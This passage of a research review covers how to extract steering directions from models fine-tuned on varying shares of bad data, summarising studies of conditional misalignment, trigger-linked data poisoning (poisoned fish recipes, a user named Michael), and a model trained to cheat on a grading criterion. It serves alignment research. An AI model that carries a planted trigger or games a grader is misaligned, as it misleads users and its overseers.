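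Dubiński and colleagues built training sets of recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The poisoned recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. After fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each set, they asked eight open-ended questions in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea, with 100 answers to each. Three of the questions gave these rates of misaligned answers for GPT-4o at the 20% dose:

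| Question | Ordinary version | Sea version |
|---|---|---|
| What to do about boredom on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |

They call this pattern conditional misalignment. On a standard truthfulness test that didn't mention the sea, the model was as accurate as the original GPT-4o. On the sea versions, misalignment rose with the share of poisoned recipes in both models. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions at any share, but its appendix shows some at higher shares, and GPT-4.1 gave them to several ordinary questions even at 10%.

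The fixed text therefore has to include the context in which the fault appears. On ordinary questions, the 10% and 30% copies of GPT-4o would behave almost identically, and the difference between them might contain little of the fault. On questions about the sea, the difference would contain more of the fault, but it would probably also reflect the topic of fish. The 30% copy was trained on three times as many fish recipes as the 10% copy, so fish is a nuisance property that differs between the copies by as much as poison does.

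Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a more general version of this dependence. They measured how far each of 822 chat prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Extracting the direction from texts at several distances from the training data would show whether it changes with the choice of text.

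### When a larger dose changes little

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Without any cue, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned at every share up to 90% insecure code. A system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string brought the fault out:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
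| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, a gap of 0.7 in the data produced a gap of only 0.027 in behavior. Some reversals were also not visible in the average. On a question that offers the model one wish, the rate fell at higher shares of insecure code. With six training runs at each of three shares, the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

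Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found that changing the share of harmful training data barely changed the rate of misaligned answers. Saxena trained three open models on harmful medical advice in which every prompt asked for the answer to appear between start and end tags. With no harmless data, 12.2–22.8% of later answers were misaligned when the question asked for the tags, and 0.0–1.0% when it did not. When Saxena added all the available harmless medical advice, without tags, the rates were 11.8–21.8% and 0.2–0.5%. Saxena calls the effect semantic containment because rewording the tag request reduced the misalignment without removing it. In Qwen 2.5 14B, a direct paraphrase lowered the rate from 21.8% to 11.2%.

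Saxena concludes that mixing harmful with harmless data plays no role in tying the fault to the tags. But the medical dataset had 1,247 harmful and 423 harmless examples, so harmful advice probably still made up about 75% of the larger mixture, and the experiment did not test lower shares. With 400 answers per condition, a rate near 22% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Two such copies would behave almost the same, so subtracting one from the other would mostly capture the effects of the harmless data and random differences between the training runs.

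The containment was also weaker in other subjects. Qwen trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 40% of the time with the tags and 16% without them.

### When clean data strengthens the fault

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a larger share of bad data made the trained model show the fault less often. They instructed Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the new copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

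Extra training does not explain the result. A copy trained on only the 5,000 lists, for as many steps as the largest mixture, still produced no German. Using 20 times as many of Michael's lists raised the rate to at most 4.0%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. Michael's lists always combine two features, the number task and the name, so the model could attribute German to either. Regularization, a preference for small changes to the model, favors the task because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller coefficient. Ordinary conversation does not contain the task, so the German never appears there. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves only the name as an explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the model expresses a fraction

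L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

of the trait when a conversation mentions the name. Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, while a and c represent the resistance to changing the task's and the name's coefficients. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500 and closely matching clean data (q = 1), the formula gives the following:

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Predicted fraction | Observed German answers |
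|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 72.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 81% | 58.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |

The last two rows have the same total, so replacing 70% of the poisoned data with clean data raised the rate from zero to its peak. The formula reproduces the shape of the results but not the exact rates. It also doesn't explain why Gemma 3 4B learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data at all.

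The effect extends to misalignment, though more weakly. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, some of which showed cheating on a grading criterion under a system prompt that asked for it. Under this prompt, the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. A copy trained only on cheating did so 6.7% of the time, and a copy trained on 20% cheating and 80% honest answers to similar tasks did so 15.7% of the time. Every run took the same number of steps. When general instructions or math problems replaced the honest answers, the rate was between 6.0% and 9.7%.

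Saxena's models learned to tie their fault to a cue without clean data, and Clarke and colleagues found the same in one experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B only on risky financial advice, under a prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models were misaligned 53.4% of the time with the prompt and 11.3% without it. A higher learning rate removed the difference, so whether a model needs clean data to learn the cue may depend on the training settings.

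The reversal matters because it can change the sign of the extracted direction. The regression account predicts that a copy trained only on poisoned lists moves slightly toward German on every prompt, while a copy trained on a mixture moves much further when the prompt mentions Michael and not at all otherwise. Clarke and colleagues report that their measurements inside two German-trained copies agree with this. If a researcher subtracts the 30% copy's activations from the 100% copy's, the resulting vector should point away from German on prompts with the name and slightly toward it on prompts without. The researcher therefore cannot infer from the share of bad data which copy has more of the fault, and has to measure each copy's behavior on the same kind of text used for the activations.

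### Bad examples of unequal strength

Even when more bad data produces more of the fault, the percentage doesn't specify which bad examples the set contains. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026) used training data attribution, which estimates from the model's gradients how much each training example contributed to a behavior. Their main model, OLMo 3 7B, gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice.

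Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Training on 5% of the data produced a rate of about 20% or as much as 60%, depending on which 5% was used. Each filtering experiment used 12 training runs with different random seeds. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

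The differences extended beyond a few extreme examples. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by influence and trained on each tenth separately, the rate was about 20 percentage points lower for the least influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points higher for the most influential. A classifier's harmfulness ratings captured only part of this. Influence also varied between models, so scores from one model family worked less well for another.

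Two training sets can have the same share of bad data and very different effects. If a researcher draws the bad examples for the 10% and 50% sets separately, the sets may differ in the kind of bad data as well as the amount. The researcher can reduce this risk by choosing the bad examples at random and including all those from the 10% set in the 50% set. Repeating the procedure with a new random selection would show how much the direction depends on the particular examples.

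Influence may also partly measure how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on the least influential 20% of the data, OLMo gave bad advice on career questions just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of it.

### What the subtraction picks up

These studies compare fine-tuned models with their originals or measure only behavior. None extracts a direction by subtracting a copy trained on less bad data from one trained on more. The closest evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on unrelated text.

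The activation differences reveal the topic of the training data clearly enough for an AI agent to identify it. The agent saw the words that each difference corresponded to and samples of text steered with it, and could give the models five prompts. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Agents without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

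The paper attributes these traces to overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so a model can predict them better by always representing that subject. To test this, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference with the original model's component. The fine-tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning data worse, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much that replacing almost any direction made its predictions worse.

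Ordinary text in the training mix weakens the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added web text:

| Documents to web texts | Share of false-fact data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.1 | 91% | Substantially weaker trace |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | Agents no longer averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the topic |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | Steered text about as unrelated to the topic as ordinary output |

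The trace does not fall in proportion to the share of bad data. A contrast between copies trained on 100% and 91% bad data could therefore contain a lot of the topic, even though the shares are close. Adding ordinary text can also weaken what the researcher wants to study. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of web text reduced the trace to the baseline level, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

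The style of the bad data can also affect activations. Wang and colleagues found that obviously wrong advice increased activation along directions for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice increased it along one for understatement. A direction extracted by varying the share of obviously wrong advice might therefore capture sarcasm as well as misalignment.

### Whether different bad data gives the same direction

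If misalignment had the same direction regardless of its source, a researcher could average the directions from several datasets and expect the parts specific to each dataset's topic to cancel out. Li and colleagues say that earlier work on convergent representations reported cosines mostly above 0.8 between misalignment directions from different datasets, but they dispute that this holds in general.

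Nadaf's results support a shared direction. Three published versions of Qwen2.5-14B were trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. Their activation shifts scored 0.90 on a measure of how far they share one direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

Nadaf also extracted a small set of directions from the original model by having it read the same responses under prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the test cannot separate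 broad misalignment from the general ability to play a bad adviser.

Li and colleagues included data in other formats. They extracted a difference of means from each fine-tuned model and compared the directions within Olmo 3.1 32B and within Qwen2.5 32B:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
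| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The direction from medical advice agreed more closely with the direction from data expressing a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos than with the direction from the same medical content written as code. The format evidently had a large effect on the direction. Changing only the format also reduced misaligned behavior by an average of 52.5%.

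The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction extracted from the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.28%. Treating the insecure-code direction as universal would therefore have more than tripled this model's rate of misaligned answers.

The two sets of results are compatible. All three of Nadaf's published models were trained on advice, the format in which Li and colleagues also found high agreement. Nadaf found that code shares most of the structure visible in the original model when prompts describe the speaker, but fine-tuning on code need not shift the activations along that structure. The removal result comes from one pair of datasets in one model, so it shows that transfer can fail but not how often. Averaging across datasets is therefore unsafe until the researcher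 has compared their directions, and high agreement among datasets in the same format may partly reflect that format.

### Controls for a training contrast

The simplest way to keep topic and format equal is to use the same prompts in every training set and change only how many have bad answers. Wang and colleagues came close to this design with their mixtures, generating correct and incorrect answers to the same requests. The researcher should choose at random which prompts get bad answers. If all the bad answers are on prompts about fish, or on prompts from a user named Michael, the clean examples can teach the model to misbehave only on those prompts.

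When the bad data has its own topic, a harmless mixture can serve as a control. For the recipes, the direction would be

v = (30% poisoned fish − 10% poisoned fish) − (30% safe fish − 10% safe fish),

where each term is the average activation of a copy trained on that mixture. The second difference removes the effect of reading more about fish, provided that this effect is the same for safe and poisoned recipes. Dubiński and colleagues generated both a safe and a poisonous recipe for every dish, so the data for this control already exist.

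Nadaf's results show how much a control trained on harmless data can matter. Training on a mixture of bad data from four subjects raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 128.2 units, but training on a harmless mixture from four subjects, with the same amount of text, raised it by 115.2. About 90% of the increase was therefore unrelated to the data being bad. Yet the copy of the model trained on bad data gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the copy trained on harmless data.

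A researcher can vary the share of bad data while keeping all the sets the same size. Every copy then takes the same number of training steps, but a larger dose of bad data means less clean data. The researcher can instead add different amounts of clean data to a fixed number of bad examples, but then the copies take different numbers of steps. Clarke and colleagues used both designs, and checked the second by training on the bad examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture. If the two designs gave similar results, the direction would be less likely to represent the length of training.

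Random seeds are harder to deal with because they affect whole copies. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the same data and given the same system prompt identified as Hitler between 0% and 90% of the time. Using more text does not average out such differences, as with the separately trained networks in autoguidance. Suppose that going from 10% to 50% bad data shifts the average activation by a vector of length 10, and that each copy also has a random shift of length 5. With one copy per dose, the expected angle between the measured direction and the true one is about 35 degrees. With four copies per dose it is about 19 degrees, and with ten about 13.

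With several copies of the model trained at each of three doses, the researcher can also run the bend test used for graded prompts. To correct for noise, the researcher has to split the copies, rather than the texts, into two halves. Directions computed from two halves of the texts would share each copy's random shift, so they would look more reliable than they are.

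## Testing the direction for correlated properties

If answers get longer in proportion to their flattery, the extracted direction mixes length with flattery. The doses still lie on a straight line, so the test for a bend cannot detect the problem, and adding doses only makes the estimate of the mixed direction more precise. To separate the two properties, the researcher has to vary flattery and length independently, which statisticians call a crossed or factorial design.

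### Varying two properties independently

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one that rises with flattery and one that rises with length. Short, mildly flattering answers average (0.2, 0.1), and long, heavily flattering answers average (0.6, 0.5). Their difference is (0.4, 0.4), which is 45 degrees from the flattery axis. Answers with medium flattery and medium length would average (0.4, 0.3), halfway between the first two averages.

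A crossed design adds the two missing combinations:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Mild flattery | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| Heavy flattery | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.5) |
| Heavy minus mild | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) |

The mild and heavy answers in each column are equally long, so the average of the two differences is (0.4, 0). Crossing therefore removes the gap in length without narrowing the gap in flattery, and the ratio of the length gap to the flattery gap is zero. Dividing the same number of answers among four groups instead of two doesn't make the average less accurate, because it still uses all of them.

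The groups don't need to be the same size, as long as the researcher subtracts within each length before averaging. But the smallest groups limit the accuracy. If 90% of the heavy answers are long and 90% of the mild ones are short, the expected squared error is about 2.8 times as large as with equal groups. If one combination of degree and length never occurs, reweighting can't replace it, so the researcher has to write those answers.

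Each additional two-level property doubles the number of groups, so crossing flattery with length, format and topic takes 16 groups. Choosing the format and topic of each answer at random, regardless of the dose of flattery, requires fewer groups. Noël applied the same idea to wording by pairing every test framing with every real-use framing.

The difference may also vary between the two columns. Suppose long, heavy flattery becomes repetitive, and the repetition raises the second number from 0.5 to 0.9. The difference is then (0.4, 0.4) among long answers but still (0.4, 0) among short ones. Subtracting the short-answer difference from the long-answer difference gives the interaction, (0, 0.4). The average difference is (0.4, 0.2), which is about 27 degrees off the flattery axis and matches neither the long answers nor the short ones. The researcher can rewrite the long answers without the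 repetition or use a separate direction for each length. An interaction of (0.2, 0) would be less serious, because flattery would have the same direction at both lengths and differ only in strength.

With more conditions, writing each comparison as a list of weights helps. For flattery, the groups with heavy flattery get +1 and those with mild flattery get −1. For length, the long groups get +1 and the short ones get −1. Multiplying a group's two weights gives its weight for the interaction. *Variational Representational Similarity Analysis (vRSA) for M/EEG* (2025) uses such weights to analyze brain recordings of people viewing 72 images, with comparisons that include human versus animal, body versus face, and their interaction. Measuring an interaction as accurately as the average difference takes four times as many answers.

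### Five checks, in order

Crossing handles only the properties the researcher thought of. The following checks look for others, starting with those that need only recorded activations.

| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Compare the direction with one built from the nuisance property alone | The contrast contains the nuisance, or the model represents the two properties similarly |
| Shuffle the doses and extract again | Noise or the procedure can produce the result |
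| Predict a dose left out of the extraction | The path bends, the doses are in the wrong order, or the direction follows something else that varied |
| Test on new wording | The direction depends on the original wording or format |
| Steer both ways and measure side effects | The vector disrupts the model or changes other properties |

Subtracting short answers from long ones at the same level of flattery gives a length direction. In the example, it is (0, 0.4), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the uncrossed direction and 0 with the crossed one. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between random directions is typically about 0.016.

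If a high cosine remains after crossing, the model may represent the two properties similarly. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.943 between the directions for warmth and empathy in Qwen3-8B. To test whether such close neighbors are distinct, the paper estimated the noise in each concept's direction by splitting its stories into two halves and extracting a direction from each. In all three models examined, the distance between each concept's direction and its nearest neighbor was at least 2.4 times the estimated noise. The directions for warmth and empathy are therefore distinguishable, but steering with one would still move the activations a long way along the other.

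Subtracting the nuisance direction afterward may not be enough. In *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of chemistry models, removing known confounds reduced the alignment between chemical properties and those confounds but left it above the level for random directions. For probes, *Excess Separability* (2026) takes the probe's accuracy and subtracts the accuracy of a classifier given only the nuisance properties.

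The researcher shuffles the doses by reassigning them at random among the answers, then repeats the whole extraction, including any search for the best layer. If none of 99 shuffles does as well as the real doses, the p-value is 1/100. Passing this test does not rule out that the direction tracks length, because shuffling breaks the link between dose and length as well as the one between dose and flattery. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) similarly notes, for models of brain recordings, that permuting the labels tests whether a result depends on them but does not rule out other confounding.

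For matched pairs, the usual shuffle randomly reverses the sign of each pair's difference. *SteerCheck* (2026) warns that the resulting vector can still align with the real one. If every pair had exactly the same difference, the shuffled average would be a short vector along the same line, and rescaling it to full length would restore the original direction or its opposite. If the pair differences were twice as long as their average vector, as in Braun's best datasets, the cosine between the shuffled and real vectors would typically be about 0.5 in absolute value. The researcher should therefore report how closely each shuffled vector aligns with the real one, and compare their lengths before rescaling.

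*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses random vectors for a different purpose. It draws them with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations to test whether any typical direction would have the same effect. It also shuffles the labels to test whether the fitting procedure alone would produce that effect.

Leaving out a dose is most informative when that dose breaks a correlation. In the example, the uncrossed direction predicts the medium dose perfectly because medium-dose answers are also medium in length. But it gives mild, long answers and heavy, short answers the same score, 0.28. A researcher who can produce only a few answers in these two combinations should save them for this test.

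*Closing the Loop* (2026) tried a related check on a music model. It subtracted the average activation for the lowest-pitched fifth of its samples from the average for the highest-pitched fifth, with 1,280 samples in each group. This is a contrast in degree, since all the music has some pitch. The paper reports that other extreme cut-offs gave similar results. However, changing the cut-offs would not separate pitch from a property that varies with it, such as the choice of instrument.

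Testing a probe on a condition left out of its training data can reveal that it has learned to recognize the conditions. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, an informal experiment on the small model Gemma 2 2B, trained probes to predict whether the model would cheat on a coding task. The probes' AUROC was 0.80–0.90 on test data from the training conditions, but near chance on a condition left out of training.

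A researcher can test whether a direction transfers to new wording by extracting it in one format and using it in another. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) builds separate vectors for each concept from open-ended English prompts, French prompts and multiple-choice questions, then tests how well each vector steers the model on English prompts. A weaker effect from the French or multiple-choice vectors indicates that they depend on the format. A stricter version keeps the vector fixed and changes the answer format.

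Steering comes last because it requires generating and judging new text. Adding the vector should increase flattery, and subtracting it should reduce it. In the Gemma experiment, adding a single internal feature and removing it each raised cheating by about 25 percentage points, which suggests that both changes disrupted the model's reasoning. The researcher should also measure length, fluency and related behaviors. *SteeringControl* (2025) cites earlier work in which steering refusal made answers less factual.

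Evaluation needs to cover the text itself as well as its projection onto the direction. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered models with vectors for mathematical concepts and then had them reread the results. In one condition the projections moved as intended, but a judge called the steered and unsteered texts the same in 95–98% of comparisons. The baseline also affected the writing. At high strength, vectors built against a single body of generic mathematics produced text in the style of a derivation.

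Successful steering does not identify a unique direction. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* finds that steering vectors with orthogonal perturbations keep 95–100% of their original effect. Successful steering also does not establish what a direction represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* finds a set of directions that could change three models' wrong answers about arithmetic to right ones. On new examples, a probe for whether the arithmetic was correct performed at chance, while a probe for the model's own prediction was perfectly accurate. Only examples that the model got wrong could distinguish correctness from the model's prediction.

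### Steering that follows the answer letters

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction follows an answer's meaning or the letter that stood for it. They used NormBank, a collection of behaviors rated taboo, normal or expected in different situations. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. The three ratings form an ordered scale, so some contrasts are graded.

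During extraction, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Gao and colleagues recorded activations just before the answer and subtracted those for the lower rating from those for the higher one. They then kept each direction fixed, reassigned the letters and steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how far steering moved the models' preferences toward the original letter and toward the intended rating, in log-likelihood and after subtracting the effect of random vectors:

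| Meaning of A, B, C | Toward the original letter | Toward the intended rating |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as extracted) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The two explanations predict the same result with the original letters. When the letters changed, the effect of steering depended mostly on the letters, and in two cases steering moved the models away from the intended rating.

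The letters had also always appeared in the same rows, so Gao and colleagues separated the two by combining the six assignments with three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, for 108 conditions. In every model, a label's place in its set, such as third for C, Z and 3, mattered more than its row. It also mattered more than the meaning in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but not in Qwen. The effect was weaker with X/Y/Z and 1/2/3 than with A/B/C.

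Gao and colleagues also steered with a direction that contained no information about social norms. They computed which change in the activations would most increase the preference for one letter over another, then averaged it over training prompts. Steering with this direction moved the models toward the original letter almost twice as much as the extracted direction did.

Recording the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, reduced the letter effect by 98%. But the resulting direction hardly moved the models toward the intended rating either, so this change did not produce a usable direction for the norm.

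The results varied across tasks. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, steering again favored the letters on average, though not in Qwen. On a third task, judging actions as bad, ok or good, steering favored the meaning under all five new assignments. That test used earlier layers in three of the four models, which may explain part of the difference. On NormBank, too, steering slightly favored the meaning in the middle of the network and favored the letters in later layers.

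Gao and colleagues reduced the problem with a crossed design, extracting a direction under each of the six letter assignments and averaging the results. The advantage of the letters shrank in all four models and remained only in Mistral, where it was small. With the averaged direction, the gain from steering fell from 4.62 to 1.26 on the original multiple-choice format but rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the models answered with the rating itself. Testing only the original format would therefore have made the worse direction look better. However, the 108 test conditions used the same six assignments as the extraction, so they do not show how well the averaged direction transfers beyond those assignments.

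Balancing the answer letters does not guarantee that a direction works in free text. Gao and colleagues also tested published directions for refusal, hallucination and sycophancy in two Llama 2 models. On multiple-choice questions, the refusal direction had a large effect that remained after swapping A and B, but it did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy direction did not increase sycophancy on multiple-choice questions but raised it by 1.1 points on a 10-point scale in free text. Multiple-choice results, including those on steering with corrupted data, therefore need a separate test in free text.

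### Filtering a direction with other classes

Contrastive covariance steering tries to remove nuisance properties without labels for them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* assumes that the researcher has examples of several other concepts as well as the target. If length or topic varies among the other concepts too, the method treats it as background. It works as follows:

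1. Average the activations for each concept, then average these averages to get the grand mean. Subtract the grand mean from the target's average to get the displacement δ.
2. For each concept, compute the scatter matrix S, which records how far its activations lie from the grand mean in every direction.
3. Compute A = S_target − r × (average S of the other concepts), where r sets how strongly to penalize variation that the other concepts show.
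4. Find the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions in which the target's scatter most exceeds the penalized scatter of the others.
5. Project δ onto these eigenvectors and use the result as the steering vector.

Suppose δ is (2, 1), with flattery as the first number and length as the second, so that it points 27 degrees away from flattery. The flattering answers vary around their own average with a variance of 1 in each number. Their mean squared distance from the grand mean is then 5 along flattery and 2 along length. If the corresponding values for the other concepts are 1 and 6, with no correlation between the two numbers, setting r = 1 gives

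A = [4, 2; 2, −4],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its leading eigenvector is about 13 degrees from flattery, and with r = 3 the angle falls to about 6 degrees. But if the other concepts' value for length were also 1, the leading eigenvector would point along δ itself, and the projection would remove nothing. The method relies on the other concepts to reveal which properties vary for unrelated reasons.

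The paper's test used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, with about 90% of the examples drawn from one group of topics. The displacement from the grand mean then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, compared with 0.071 after filtering. The imbalance cut the unfiltered vector's score from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. The filtered vector scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 achieved by using topic labels to remove the topic direction.

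In the main comparison, the method beat six other ways of steering in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. With the same settings for every concept, it still came first in 10 of the 12. A simple instruction in the prompt did better than the method on AxBench, scoring 0.97 to the method's 0.78 in Llama and 1.03 to its 0.84 in Gemma.

The method needs enough examples to estimate each concept's scatter, though most of the benefit came from adding just five to ten other concepts. Using related concepts as background is risky. For example, including warmth as background for empathy could remove much of what they share. The paper did not test high and low doses of the same trait. Low-dose answers would make a poor background because they also vary in the target, so the filter would penalize the direction it is meant to keep.

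### Splitting a direction into parts

Steering vector dissection breaks a direction into smaller components that a researcher can inspect and remove. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, begin with the individual tokens on each side of the contrast:

1. Match each token's activation on the positive side with the most similar one on the negative side, and subtract. Similar activations often share a word, so the difference mostly reflects the context.
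2. Train a small sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 16 directions, using about four at a time and only positive multiples.
3. Steer with each of the 16 directions separately, and have a language model describe what changes.
4. Check the descriptions on new prompts, and discard directions that are irrelevant, unreliable or redundant.
5. Subtract the component along any unwanted direction from the original difference of means.

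If the original direction is (0.4, 0.4) and one component is pure length, (0, 1), the last step gives (0.4, 0).

Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the method to a contrast between medical questions and general instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the components included cell signaling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. The researchers measured how similar each direction's effects were across prompts. The average component was more consistent than the difference of means in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. Part of this advantage came from discarding the less reliable components.

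The other dataset contrasted the most severely unsafe answers with safe ones. Its difference of means contained components for declining requests as well as for harmfulness.

The components are not unique. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, produced components that were similarly consistent but had different meanings, and the results also depend on the number of directions and the random starting point. The autoencoder needs many examples (Hiramatsu and colleagues sampled 8,192 per side), and the evaluation relies on language models at almost every stage. The components also did not cover all the concepts in the data.

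Dissection cannot separate properties that always appear together. If flattery and length rose in the same ratio in every difference, a single direction could reconstruct every difference, and training would not favor splitting that direction in the autoencoder. Contrastive covariance steering could still remove length if it varied enough among the other concepts. Without such concepts, the researcher needs new examples in which flattery and length vary independently.

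### Choosing between a clean and a graded contrast

Suppose the target feature adds a vector t and the nuisance adds a perpendicular vector u. The expected angle between the extracted direction and t is then roughly

tan(angle) = √((gap in nuisance × length of u)² + noise²) / (gap in target × length of t),

where noise is the expected length of the random error. The researcher should choose the contrast with the smaller angle.

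A clean contrast is the better default when the target model itself treats the baseline as free of the feature and the researcher can cross or balance the main nuisance properties. With the noise from the earlier examples, a crossed clean contrast with 800 examples per side would be about 9 degrees off the true direction, while a crossed graded contrast with a target gap of 0.3 would be about 12 degrees off even with 5,000 per side.

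Pairs that differ in degree are preferable when no clean baseline exists, or when they reduce the difference in the correlated property by a larger factor than the difference in the target property and there are enough examples to overcome the noise. If the pairs differ in intensity, the activations also have to move in a straight line over the range of intensities used. If both differences shrink by the same factor, using pairs that differ in degree only adds noise, and it is better to vary the two properties independently.

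No published experiment appears to have tested this rule by extracting the same behavior both ways.

A direct test would start with a behavior that has a good clean baseline, such as flattery, so that a reference direction is available. The researcher would write plain, mildly flattering and heavily flattering answers to the same prompts, with each level appearing in every combination of length and format. The researcher would reserve half the prompts for a large, balanced clean contrast, which would supply the reference direction.

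The researcher would use the other half to build clean and graded contrasts with known imbalances in length, with the same number of answers for each. The graded contrasts should include both mixtures of plain and heavy flattery and comparisons of mild with heavy flattery, because only the comparisons depend on the path being straight. The researcher would then vary the gap, the imbalance and the number of answers, and measure each direction's angle from the reference. The reference might contain an unnoticed nuisance, so the researcher should also steer open-ended answers in both directions and have judges who do not know which vector was used score flattery, length and fluency. The steering strengths should be set so that each vector changes flattery by the same amount, which makes the side effects comparable.

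Existing data could support a smaller version of this test. NormBank has three ordered ratings for the same behavior in different situations, and the safety dataset that Hiramatsu and colleagues used contains answers graded by severity. Neither dataset replaces the crossed design, because other properties may change along with the rating or severity.

The rule predicts that the graded contrast will do better only where the formula gives it the smaller angle. The rule would be wrong for a behavior if the graded contrast had a much smaller ratio of gaps and plenty of examples, but an unbalanced clean contrast still came closer to the reference and steered with fewer side effects.
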